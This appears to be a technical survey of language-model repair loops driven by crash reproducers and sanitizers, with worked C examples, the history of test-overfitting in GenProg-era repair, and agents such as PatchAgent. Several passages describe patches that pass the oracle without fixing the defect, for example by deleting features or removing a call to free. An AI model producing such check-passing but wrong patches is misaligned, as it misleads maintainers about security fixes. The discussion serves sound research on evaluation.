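# Language-model repair loops driven by crash reproducers and sanitizers

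## The repair loop, reproducers and sanitizers

Crash-driven repair fixes security bugs automatically. A program built around a large language model starts with source code, an input that makes the compiled code crash, and a diagnostic report of the crash. The model edits the source, the surrounding program rebuilds it and runs the crashing input again, and the cycle repeats until the crash stops. The crashing input is called a reproducer, though many papers call it a "proof of concept" (PoC) or "proof of vulnerability" (PoV). Most of the research concerns C and C++, where a small memory-handling mistake can make a program vulnerable to attack.

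Interest in the method comes from a backlog of bugs. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, point to thousands that automated testing has found, with reproducers, but that developers have no time to triage. Reproducers also provide an easy, automatic way to test any proposed fix, which makes a loop possible.

### Memory errors and the tools that find them

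A C program requests memory in blocks and has to keep track of their sizes itself. The function `malloc` allocates blocks from an area called the heap, and `free` returns them to it. C does not prevent a program from writing past the end of a block (a heap overflow) or using a block after returning it (a use after free). The hardware often doesn't detect these memory errors. The stray write overwrites adjacent data, and the program continues with a corrupted value and fails much later, or never. An attacker who controls the input can sometimes control what the stray write changes and thereby take over the program.

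A fuzzer looks for such errors by running a program on huge numbers of machine-made inputs. libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project, starts from a collection of sample files and mutates them at random. The compiler adds instructions that record which parts of the code each run reaches, and the fuzzer keeps any mutated input that reaches new code and mutates it further. When a run crashes, the fuzzer writes the input to disk under a name such as `crash-` followed by a checksum, according to LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation. That file is the reproducer. Replaying it means passing it back to the same program, which runs it without any mutation. In other languages the reproducer may be a small program instead of a data file. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collects 112 bugs, and every Go and Rust case among them has a reproducer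 of that kind.

A harness passes the bytes that a fuzzer produces to a library's functions. In libFuzzer it is a function named `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`, which receives an array of bytes and its length and calls the library with them. It must tolerate any input, however malformed, and should behave the same way on every run. LLVM advises keeping harnesses narrow, with one for each data format if a library parses several. A reproducer therefore exercises only the library code that its harness reaches. Google's *Glossary* for OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, recommends keeping the same function for regression tests.

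AddressSanitizer turns a silent memory error into an immediate stop. It consists of a compiler option and a run-time library. The library sets aside an eighth of the address space as shadow memory, in which one byte describes eight bytes of the program's own memory: 0 if the program may touch all eight, a number *k* from 1 to 7 if it may touch only the first *k*, and a negative value if it may touch none. Before each read or write the compiler inserts a check. For an access of 1, 2 or 4 bytes at address *a*, with shadow byte *k*, the program stops if

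    k ≠ 0  and  (a mod 8) + size of access > k

The library also replaces `malloc` and `free`. Its `malloc` surrounds each block with forbidden strips, called redzones, so that a small overflow hits a forbidden byte. Its `free` marks the whole block as forbidden and holds it in a queue, called the quarantine, so that a late access hits forbidden memory instead of a newer block at the same address. Both functions save the call stack for error reports. In *AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 paper that introduced the tool, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% and a 3.4-fold increase in memory use. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation now gives a typical slowdown of two times.

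A report from AddressSanitizer is strong evidence of a memory error. *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, states that the tool produces no false positives if the whole program is built properly with it. A run without a report is weaker evidence, because the tool misses some errors. An access that skips over a redzone into another live block passes the check, and so can a use after free, once enough later allocations have pushed the old block out of quarantine. Trail of Bits also lists two other kinds of error that the tool can miss, overflows from one field of a structure into the next and errors in memory that a program manages with its own allocator. Other sanitizers detect other faults, such as reads of uninitialised memory, and each needs its own compiler flag.

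### An overflow and two repairs

The following invented code prepares fields for a comma-separated table. The format puts double quotes around a field and doubles any quote inside it, so `a"b` should become `"a""b"`.

```c
 1  #include <stdlib.h>
 2  #include <string.h>
 3
 4  static size_t quoted_size(const char *s) {
 5      return strlen(s) + 3;             /* outer quotes, final zero byte */
 6  }
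 7
 8  static void write_quoted(char *out, const char *s) {
 9      *out++ = '"';
10      for (; *s; s++) {
11          if (*s == '"') *out++ = '"';  /* double an inner quote */
12          *out++ = *s;
13      }
14      *out++ = '"';
15      *out = '\0';
16  }
17
18  char *quote_field(const char *s) {
19      char *buf = malloc(quoted_size(s));
20      write_quoted(buf, s);
21      return buf;
22  }
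```

The mistake is on line 5. Three extra bytes cover the two outer quotes and the zero byte that ends every C string, but not the additional quote that line 11 writes. For the field `a"b`, line 19 obtains six bytes and `write_quoted` fills seven. An ordinary allocator rounds such a small request up, so the seventh byte would probably fall into unused space with no visible effect. With AddressSanitizer the program stops and prints a report, abridged here:

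```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x502000000016
WRITE of size 1 at 0x502000000016 thread T0
    #0 in write_quoted csv.c:15
    #1 in quote_field csv.c:20
    #2 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput harness.c:8
0x502000000016 is located 0 bytes after 6-byte region
    [0x502000000010,0x502000000016)
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in quote_field csv.c:19
    #2 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput harness.c:8
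```

The top line gives the tool's best guess at the type of error, and the address. The next line describes the access, a one-byte write in the program's main thread. The numbered lines are the crash stack, innermost call first. The program was at line 15 of `write_quoted`, which was called from line 20 of `quote_field`, which was called by the harness. "0 bytes after" means the address is immediately past the end of the six-byte block. The tool flags the write because the address leaves remainder 6 when divided by 8, and adding the one-byte access size gives 7, which exceeds the block's shadow byte of 6. The last group of lines is the call stack from when the block was allocated. A use-after-free report also includes the stack for the call that freed the block.

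`quoted_size`, the function with the mistake in it, is on neither stack. It had already returned when the invalid write happened. Engineers at Meta, who released a repair benchmark called AutoPatchBench in 2025, found that this is common in real crashes. Something corrupts the program's state early on, and the cause may not be in any function in the stack trace.

A crash-site fix changes the code where the failure shows. Here `quote_field` could pass the block's size to `write_quoted`, which would stop writing when the block is full:

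```c
static void write_quoted(char *out, size_t cap, const char *s) {
    char *last = out + cap - 1;           /* keep room for the zero byte */
    *out++ = '"';
    for (; *s && out < last; s++) {
        if (*s == '"') *out++ = '"';
        if (out < last) *out++ = *s;
    }
    if (out < last) *out++ = '"';
    *out = '\0';
}
```

No field can overflow the buffer any more. But `a"b` now comes out as `"a""b`, without its closing quote, and whatever reads the table will take the next comma for part of the field. A root-cause fix changes the place where the bad value first arises, in this case the size:

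```c
static size_t quoted_size(const char *s) {
    size_t n = strlen(s) + 3;
    for (; *s; s++)
        if (*s == '"') n++;
    return n;
}
```

The block now has seven bytes and the output is correct. Both patches build and stop the crash, and both pass the project's existing tests if those tests quote only plain words. A test that compares the output for `a"b` with the exact expected text would tell the patches apart. Le and colleagues call this a developer's test. Maintainers often add one along with their own fix, so the repair program normally has no access to it.

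### The loop

In outline, the surrounding program works like this:

```
repair(source, reproducer, report, tests, budget):
    errors = none
    repeat up to budget times:
        code  = find relevant code(source, report, errors)
        patch = model's edit(report, code, errors)
        trial = fresh copy of source + patch

        if trial does not build with the sanitizer:
            errors = compiler messages;      try again
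        if trial crashes on reproducer:
            errors = new sanitizer report;   try again
        if trial fails any of tests:
            errors = output of failed tests; try again

        return patch        # stop at the first pass
    return no patch
```

The details vary between systems. The basic patch generator that Meta published with its benchmark builds the patched program and replays the reproducer but runs no existing tests. *ContraFix* (2026), a repair system for C and C++, gives the model the exact text of its failed edit along with the error messages, and restores the clean source before each new candidate. In a general-purpose coding agent, the model rather than the surrounding program issues the build and test commands, and the session ends when the model signals that it is finished or reaches its step limit. A separate grader then runs the checks.

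The verdict of the checks, whoever arranges them, serves as the oracle, the automatic test that decides whether to accept a patch. This test can require very little. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a repair as successful if the patched code compiles and the original reproducer no longer triggers the sanitizer's report. They note that the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, also used sanitizers to judge both automatic bug finding and repair.

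Testing whether the software still crashes on the reproducer takes some care. A good patch will often make the software reject a malformed file and exit with an error code, which a careless script would count as a failure. Le and colleagues therefore wrote replay scripts that signal failure only for a crash connected with the vulnerability, though no step in the loop examines why the crash stopped.

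### Plausible and correct patches

The usual vocabulary for this gap goes back to Qi, Long and colleagues (2015). *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* defines a plausible patch as one that gives correct outputs for all the inputs in the test suite. In crash-driven repair, the test suite includes replaying the reproducer, which checks for an error report and ignores the output, so "plausible" now covers any patch that passes the oracle in use.

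Let *T* be the finite set of checks in that oracle, *D* the set of inputs that the program has to handle, and *S(x)* the set of acceptable behaviours on input *x*. Malformed inputs belong to *D* as well; for them the acceptable behaviour may be a clean refusal. Then

    Plausible(T) = { patches whose program passes every check in T }
    Correct      = { patches whose program behaves within S(x) for every x in D }

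If the checks require nothing beyond what *S* requires, every correct patch is in Plausible(*T*). Adding checks can only shrink Plausible(*T*). A loop can mistakenly accept any patch that is in Plausible(*T*) but not in Correct. If *T* consists of a replay of `a"b` and some tests on plain words, both repairs above are plausible, but only the second is correct. The first is an example of oracle overfitting, which means that it satisfies the oracle without repairing the defect. The term does not imply that the model intended this.

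Wang and colleagues describe the same relation in program-analysis terms, calling replay-based oracles complete but not sound. These oracles accept correct patches, but a patch that passes may still fail on paths they don't test. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes another repair system, gives the example of a patch that eliminates the symptom by removing a critical function.

The definition of Correct is hard to apply because *D* is usually too large to enumerate and, for most software, nobody has written *S* down. The maintainers' own patch is a useful guide to *S*, but other patches can also be correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a set of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developers' versions. They also warn that a test can be too strict, for instance by requiring one particular error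 message. A correct patch can then fail the test, so the correct patches are no longer a subset of those that pass. Some users will also accept a patch that is not fully correct. *CodeMechanic* (2026) distinguishes a mitigation, which safely blocks the reported bad access for now, from a permanent repair, and notes that a passing replay implies neither.

### What a clean replay establishes

A clean replay establishes that this input, in this build, no longer triggers a detected error. Each part of that sentence limits it.

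Suppose the model changes the 3 on line 5 to a 4. The field `a"b` now gets the seven bytes it needs, the replay is clean, and the output is correct. But the field `a"b"c`, which has two inner quotes, overflows the new buffer by one byte on the same line as before. The edit changes the right quantity in the right function but doesn't fix the defect. `a"b"c` is a reproducer variant, a different input that triggers the same underlying defect, and the loop above never tries one.

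The build matters because the sanitizer's checks exist only where the compiler has inserted them. Without AddressSanitizer, the unpatched program would probably replay `a"b` without reporting an error. LLVM also documents an attribute that disables the checks for a single function, so a source edit can change what the build detects as well as what the program does. Even a fully instrumented build would miss a bad write if a patch shifted it far enough to land in another live block. AddressSanitizer looks for invalid memory accesses, so it would also not detect a missing quote mark at the end of a field.

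A single clean run doesn't show that a bug is fixed, because some bugs, such as those that depend on the relative timing of two threads, crash only on some runs. Le and colleagues therefore replay each reproducer ten times and require every run to be clean. If an unrepaired bug crashes on half of its runs, and the runs are independent, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten. If it crashes on one run in ten, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

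A replay that still crashes is more informative, since a correct patch should prevent a crash on the original input, though Le and colleagues call a stopped crash necessary but insufficient. However, AddressSanitizer exits at the first error it detects, so when an input triggers two separate defects, it reports only the first. If the patch correctly repairs that defect, the program then crashes at the second. The loop records a failed attempt, and only comparing the new report with the old one shows that the patch may have been right.

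## Test-passing but wrong patches in program repair before language models

By 2012, several research systems for automatic repair could edit a C program, run its tests on the edited version, and repeat this until some version passed, a method called generate and validate. Their developers mostly counted any passing patch as a repair. In 2015, other researchers examined the patches one by one and found that very few fixed the bug.

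### GenProg's search

GenProg, the best known of these systems, evolves patches by random variation and selection. It needs the source code, a test that fails because of the bug, and a few tests that pass. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg* (2012), describe the search as follows:

1. Parse the program into a tree of statements, such as assignments, calls, conditionals and loops. GenProg edits whole statements and never the expressions inside them.
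2. Run the tests and log which statements execute. A statement that only the failing test reaches gets weight 1. One that a passing test also reaches usually gets 0.01. All others get 0, and GenProg leaves them alone.
3. Create 40 variants of the program by random edits, choosing places according to the weights. An edit deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a copy of another after it. The copies come from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it in another.
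4. Compile each variant, run the tests and compute its fitness:

        fitness = (originally passing tests that it passes)
                  + 10 × (originally failing tests that it passes)

A variant that doesn't compile scores 0. The search keeps half of the variants, favouring the fitter ones, recombines pairs of them by exchanging the later parts of their edited statements, and mutates the results. It stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations. It then removes every edit that a passing variant can lose without failing a test, and the remaining edits form the patch.

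One GenProg example closely resembles crash-driven repair. The web server nullhttpd doesn't check the length that a client declares for uploaded data, so a negative length makes it overflow a heap buffer. The failing test sends a known exploit and then requests an ordinary page, which a crashed server cannot deliver. GenProg found a five-line patch that routes uploads through an existing function that checks the length. But when the passing tests included no upload, GenProg produced a patch that disabled uploads entirely, which also stopped the crash and passed every test.

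Le Goues and colleagues knew of this danger and tested three server patches further. They sent each patched program 100,000 random requests and ten variants of the original exploit. The patches introduced no new failures and blocked every variant. But one patch, for the PHP interpreter, disabled single-character string replacement, so the function returned its input unchanged. They reported this loss themselves and argued that disabling a feature is often a legitimate response to an attack. Random requests and exploit variants could not have revealed the loss, because removing a feature leaves a program with fewer ways to crash.

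GenProg became famous for a claim from a larger trial. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, for about $8 each.

### The 2015 re-examination

Qi and colleagues downloaded the published patches of GenProg and two of its successors, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with a purely random one, and AE is a deterministic system that tries to skip equivalent patches. They applied each patch, reran the tests and compared the output with the correct output. Then they read the patches that passed and, for each wrong one, wrote a test that exposed the fault. The table gives numbers of defects, and its last row is for Kali, a system they built themselves.

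| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from faulty test scripts. Of the 78 scripts for the image library libtiff, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success. They accepted 137 patches that produced wrong output on the test inputs. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and the harness executed it with the patched interpreter and discarded the lower eight bits of the exit status. A patch that made the interpreter crash while running the test script could therefore count as a success. Qi and colleagues call such a test a weak proxy, meaning that it checks some property easier to observe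 than correct output.

The second drop, from 18 to 2, came from patches that gave the right output on every test but were still wrong, rather than from faulty scripts. Usually, the failing test was the only one that used the broken feature, so deleting the feature made the whole suite pass. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Some patches made the program less safe. One libtiff bug was a wrongly coded integer overflow check, and the patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that let remote attackers run code. Another patch left gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file.

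Kali tests how much a tool can repair by only removing or disabling code. It can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert a `return`. These edits gave fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each defect it patched, and Kali usually found a patch within tens of minutes. It matched or beat all three older systems on both plausible and correct patches. Its three correct patches were for bugs where removing code was the right fix. For 24 other defects in the benchmark, its patches passed the tests but were wrong, so a tool could appear to repair these defects without being able to write any new logic. Later researchers tried forbidding the kinds of edit that tend to produce such patches, and called these edits anti-patterns.

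Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests excluded the wrong patches, but GenProg still found no correct ones, probably because its edits could not express them.

Qi and colleagues classified 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs" as deliberate changes in what the programs did. They judged whether patches were correct by reading code, though they report that their judgements always agreed with the developers' own patches.

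### Held-out tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), replaced that judgement with a measurement. They adapted the machine-learning practice of training a system on one set of examples and testing it on another. They used 998 faulty versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote the first from the assignment's text. KLEE, a tool that analyses code to find inputs that reach its different branches, generated most of the second from a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the second suite on the results.

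The median patch from both GenProg and RSRepair passed all of the tests used to build it and 75% of the held-out tests. On average, GenProg's patches passed 68.7% of the held-out tests and RSRepair's passed 72.1%. Patches built with more of the instructor's tests did better on the held-out tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

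Reversing the roles made matters worse. Patches built with the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests, and one example shows why. A student had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers `n1`, `n2` and `n3`. The student's version failed on one KLEE test, `med(2, 0, 1)`, and GenProg's patch included the line

```c
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

This rule for finding the median is wrong in general, but the patched function passes all six KLEE tests because `med(2, 0, 1)` is the only one whose second number is smaller than its first, and its median is the third number. On the instructor's seven tests, the original function failed one, and the patched function fails two others, for example returning 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. The KLEE suite missed these errors even though it executed every branch of the model solution.

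Two possible remedies for overfitting had little effect. GenProg's last step, which strips a patch down to its essential edits, didn't reduce it. Smith and colleagues also combined several patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer, but this gave at most a negligible improvement because the patches were too alike for their errors to cancel out.

The programs in this study were short, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and nearly all of their failures were wrong answers. Only 76 of the 8,884 test failures were segmentation faults, in which the operating system stops a program for an invalid memory access. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a patch for a memory error in a large library will be wrong.

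### How rare correct patches are

The 2015 studies left open whether a better search would find the correct patches. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted how many correct patches there were to find. They used the 69 real bugs in the GenProg benchmark and two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, which can build new conditions and replace values as well as move statements. Both systems search the same space, the set of all patches their edit rules can produce. SPR orders candidates by hand-written rules, while Prophet ranks them by how likely they are to be correct, as estimated by a statistical model trained on human developers' patches.

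For 45 of the 69 bugs, no version of the search space contained a correct patch, so any patch that either system accepted for them was wrong. For 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one correct patch. Plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests, were far more common. With 12 hours per bug, Prophet in its standard configuration found 2,564 plausible patches for bugs outside PHP, of which 7 were correct, and 285 for the PHP bugs, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the set has.

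They then enlarged the search space, allowing edits to 2,000 suspicious statements instead of 200 and adding richer conditions and replacement values. Adding up their results for PHP and the other programs gives:

| System and search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch accepted first | Wrong patch accepted first | Nothing accepted in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
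| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The larger search space contained correct patches for five more bugs, yet Prophet repaired nine fewer. Sometimes it ran out of time, but more often it found a wrong patch that passed the tests before it reached the correct one. A system that stops at the first patch that passes its checks, like the loop in the previous section, risks accepting a wrong patch in the same way whenever its range of possible edits grows faster than its ability to rank them.

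Ranking made a large difference outside PHP, though. Long and Rinard considered a developer who reads up to ten plausible patches per bug and stops at a correct one. With standard Prophet's ordering, that developer would find correct patches for 5 bugs outside PHP, compared with an expected 2.1 if the same patches came in random order. For PHP, the figures were 11 and 10.4. The knowledge learned from human patches helped most where the tests were weak, as they usually are in crash-driven repair.

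ClearView, an earlier system for patching running programs under attack, observes normal runs and records conditions that always hold. After a crash or an out-of-bounds write, it looks for a recorded condition that the attack violated and generates a patch to enforce it. In a trial, it stopped attacks on nine of ten Firefox vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of those nine patches correct. The patched browser also handled 57 harmless web pages that ClearView had not observed before.

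### Fuzzing the patched program

More tests would help catch wrong patches, but somebody has to supply the expected output for each one. Memory errors can be detected without an expected output, because any input that makes the program access invalid memory is evidence of a fault. A fuzzer can therefore generate the inputs, and a crash detector can flag those that trigger an error.

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) introduced a patch filter called Opad. It takes the patches that a repair system has accepted, generates new inputs by fuzzing, and runs the patched programs on them. Two oracles check the runs, one for crashes and one for memory-safety violations. Opad then uses a score called the O-measure to decide whether to discard a patch as overfitted.

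Fix2Fit, the system in *Crash Avoiding Program Repair* (2019), uses fuzzing during the patch search. It keeps a pool of candidate patches that behave alike on all the tests so far. Its fuzzer gives priority to inputs on which those candidates behave differently, because an input that every candidate handles in the same way cannot help to choose among them. The system then discards candidates that crash. Its developers evaluated it on real vulnerabilities, including some from OSS-Fuzz. The method gives more confidence that a surviving patch is free of crashes, but no guarantee. ExtractFix, a related system from *Beyond Tests* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019), derives a general condition from a single crash instead of searching for more inputs.

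The comma-separated-table code from the previous section shows what this kind of filtering can do. Suppose the pool contains four patches, all of which stop the crash on `a"b`:

| Candidate patch | `a"b` | `a"b"c` | `a"b"c"d` | Output correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate one more byte | clean | crash | crash | not for every field |
| Allocate two more bytes | clean | clean | crash | not for every field |
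| Stop writing when the block is full | clean | clean | clean | no |
| Allocate a byte for each inner quote | clean | clean | clean | yes |

A fuzzer that tries a second and a third inner quote eliminates the first two patches. It can also find that the last two behave differently, but neither crashes, so checking for crashes gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also gives no reason to reject a patch that deletes the whole feature. Fuzzing with a crash oracle is therefore better at catching incomplete memory fixes than lost functionality, which it catches poorly and which was the dominant fault in the 2015 results.

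### What carries over to language models

A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, including bug fixes. It doesn't pick statements at random, and it can write statements that appear nowhere in the program. The rule for accepting patches has changed much less, since the loop still keeps the first patch that passes.

A small calculation separates the two influences. Let *c* be the chance that one attempt produces a correct patch, and *w* the chance that it produces a wrong patch that passes the checks. If attempts are independent and alike, and the loop stops at the first pass, then

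    P(accepted patch is wrong) = w / (c + w)

The share of accepted patches that are wrong, *w*/(*c* + *w*), does not depend on the number of attempts. A larger budget makes the loop more likely to accept a patch, but it doesn't make that patch more trustworthy. If correct patches (*c*) and wrong but passing ones (*w*) each make up 30% of a model's attempts, half of its accepted patches are wrong. On a harder bug, *c* might fall to 3% while *w* stays at 30%, because a crude guard against the crash is as easy to write as before. About 91% of accepted patches would then be wrong. Real loops feed errors back to the model, so their attempts are not independent, but the goal is still to raise *c* relative to *w*.

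Prophet is the best early evidence that language models should overfit less. It searched the same space as SPR under the same tests, and its model of human patches raised the number of bugs with a correct first patch from 11 to 15. A language model draws on a far richer record of human code, and it can use variable names, comments and the sanitizer's report, none of which GenProg used. It may also produce correct patches for bugs where GenProg could not. On this view, *c* rises a great deal, and the old failure rates were due more to crude generators than to the limits of testing.

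The opposing argument draws on the same experiments. When Prophet's search space grew, its wrong first patches rose from 4 to 11, even though it kept its learned model. A language model's space of possible edits is larger than any Long and Rinard tried, and it includes every deletion available to Kali. Learning from people does not fully prevent overfitting either, because people also overfit. Smith and colleagues ran their held-out tests on the students' own final programs and found no statistically significant difference from the tools' patches, although the students had read the assignment and the tools had not. The students were beginners, so the comparison is weaker evidence about models trained on professional code.

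The acceptance test in crash-driven repair is also weaker than the one in most of these studies. A replay ignores the program's output, so it is a weak proxy for correctness, much like libtiff's exit codes. A stronger test is hard to write because the correct response to a malformed file is often unknown. Qi and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to find it may be to fix the program by hand first.

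Neither argument establishes a rate for today's models, since both extrapolate from systems that worked differently. Both support stricter checks, which lower *w* regardless of what wrote the patch. Rejecting GenProg's wrong patches left no patches. But a model that can write the correct patch may find it on a later attempt, if the loop has not already stopped at a wrong one.

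## How repair agents turn a sanitizer report into a patch

The basic loop needs a way to find the relevant code. A large project may contain millions of lines, and the faulty function may be missing from the crash stack, as `quoted_size` was in the comma-separated-table example. Systems published since 2024 differ mainly in how they search for that function and how much of the search they leave to the model. Each study measured success with its own oracle, and most reported rates count plausible patches.

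### Listing the functions that ran

CodeRover-S is a version of AutoCodeRover, an agent that fixes bugs from the reports people write on GitHub. Those reports usually describe the problem in words and mention the parts of the program involved, whereas a sanitizer report contains little more than the error type and stack traces. To give the model more information, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, compile the program with a hook at the start and end of every function, run the reproducer, and log which functions call which. They remove library and logging calls and append the remaining function names to the sanitizer report, starting with those that ran closest to the crash.

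For the comma-separated-table code, the list would include `quoted_size`. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a real case from Kamailio, an internet telephony server. Its developers fixed a heap overflow by changing the function `skip_name`, which ran during the replay but was not on the crash stack.

The model searches the source code for functions and classes by name. Once it has enough context, it picks the locations likely to be faulty and writes a patch. The patch prompt lists the variables in scope with their types because, without a structure's definition, the model may make up field names that cause the patch to fail to compile. CodeRover-S allows up to six attempts at writing a patch and up to three passes through the whole process, including the search. It stops at the first patch that passes the replay. If none does, it outputs the best failed patch, such as one that compiles.

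With GPT-4o as its model, CodeRover-S stopped the crash for 52.6% of 588 C and C++ bugs from OSS-Fuzz. The evaluation checked each patch by replaying the original input and ran no functional tests. Agentless, a general coding system using the same model, stopped the crash for 30.9%. Agentless locates the bug and then repairs it in a fixed sequence, whereas the model in CodeRover-S chooses its own searches. Zhang, Wang and colleagues consider this freedom useful, but CodeRover-S also received more information about each crash, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. VulMaster, an older tool that expects someone to mark the faulty line in advance, was given lines guessed by an automatic method. It produced only one plausible patch across all the bugs, which deleted a function call.

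### Guiding the model's search and reasoning

*PATCHAGENT*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, describes a system that gives a model some of the tools a developer would use and corrects how the model uses them. PatchAgent is built around three commands, which display a range of lines, find the definition of a name, and validate a patch. Its inputs are the source code, a sanitizer report, at least one reproducer and a set of functional tests.

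They first tried the three commands alone on a bug in wasm3, a WebAssembly interpreter. The function `GetOpInfo` returns a pointer into a table without properly checking the index, and its caller crashes when it reads through that pointer. The model viewed three lines around the crash and found the variable that held the pointer, but never looked up `GetOpInfo`. It guessed that a range check in the caller would help, but the patch failed, and after a restart the model produced similar patches. A human expert read more of the surrounding code, looked up `GetOpInfo` and added the check there.

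Yu and colleagues then inserted a layer of ordinary code between the model and the commands. The layer has four mechanisms, which the researchers switched off one at a time on a sample of 75 bugs. With all four on, PatchAgent repaired 77.3% of the sample.

| Mechanism | What it does | Repair rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction | Widens narrow requests for code and corrects wrong line numbers in patches | 38.7% |
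| Automatic look-ups | Performs the next look-up when it is obvious, and returns both results together | 62.7% |
| Report rewriting | Removes memory addresses and other noise, explains terms and suggests repairs | 64.0% |
| Failed-patch feedback | Shows the model earlier failures and tells it to avoid similar patches | 70.7% |

The clerical corrections mattered most. Without them GPT-4o, the model in this test, struggled even to write a patch in the right format.

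Besides the usual build, replay and functional tests, PatchAgent checks for new memory leaks, because the models sometimes removed a use after free by deleting the call to `free`. AddressSanitizer then has no invalid access to report, but the program leaks the memory. The agent stops at the first patch that passes. If it uses up the budget for one round, it starts over, repeating this until the total budget runs out. Validation took about three quarters or more of the running time.

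Yu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 178 bugs from 30 C and C++ programs. For 92.1% of the bugs, at least one model produced a patch that passed every check. Claude 3 Opus, the best single model, repaired 84.8% of the bugs at an average of $2.15 per repaired bug, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired 71.9% at $0.10. These rates are well above that of CodeRover-S despite the stricter oracle, but the bugs and most of the models were different. Of the 33,336 patches that failed, about 6% (some 1,900) passed the earlier checks but failed the functional tests. An oracle that only replays the reproducer, like the one in the CodeRover-S study, would have accepted them.

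CodeRover-S and PatchAgent both had more trouble with bugs involving freed memory than with overflows. CodeRover-S stopped the crash for 18 of 20 out-of-bounds reads but only 19 of 55 uses after free. With Claude 3 Opus, PatchAgent repaired 108 of 125 overflows but only 14 of 23 bugs that involved freeing memory wrongly or using it afterwards. A bounds check can often contain an overflow where it happens, but to repair a use after free, the model has to work out which parts of the program still hold a pointer to the freed block.

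*Logs In, Patches Out* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents San2Patch, which applies tree-of-thought prompting to the sanitizer's log. The model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising, so one early wrong guess doesn't have to determine the patch. The paper's own test set has 27 tasks from four projects. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes San2Patch's oracle as a replay of the original crashing input plus the projects' own tests, which is close to PatchAgent's oracle.

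### The AI Cyber Challenge

AIxCC tested complete systems, which had to find and repair bugs without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers sent them 53 challenges made from real open-source projects in C and Java, of which 48 counted towards the score. Some challenges covered a whole codebase and others only a recent change. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by members of the winning team, reports that experts wrote most of the 63 target vulnerabilities by hand so that the models could not have seen the fixes in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

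A reproducer for a vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both values fell over time to half at the deadline. A team could also bundle a patch with the matching reproducer or a static-analysis warning. A bundle could earn up to 7 points, or lose up to 7 if any part was wrong. The organisers scored each patch against the reproducers from all the teams, and *PatchIsland* adds that they later reviewed the patches by hand. A patch that only blocked its own reproducer was therefore unlikely to count.

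Wrong submissions also reduced a team's total for the challenge in question. The reduction was negligible if 90% of its submissions were accurate, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were. With *r* as the accurate share, these figures fit the formula

    multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The penalty for a wrong patch is mild. A team with one accepted reproducer worth 2 points loses 0.125 points by adding a wrong patch and gains up to 6 by adding a correct one. When a correct patch is worth the full 6 points, adding a patch raises the team's expected score if the patch has more than about a 2% chance of being correct. Bundling the patch was riskier, and wrong patches caused seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final. Frequent errors could still affect a team's ranking. Only 31.7% of Theori's patch submissions were accurate, and the team lost 16.3 points in penalties and finished third, 8.7 points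 behind Trail of Bits.

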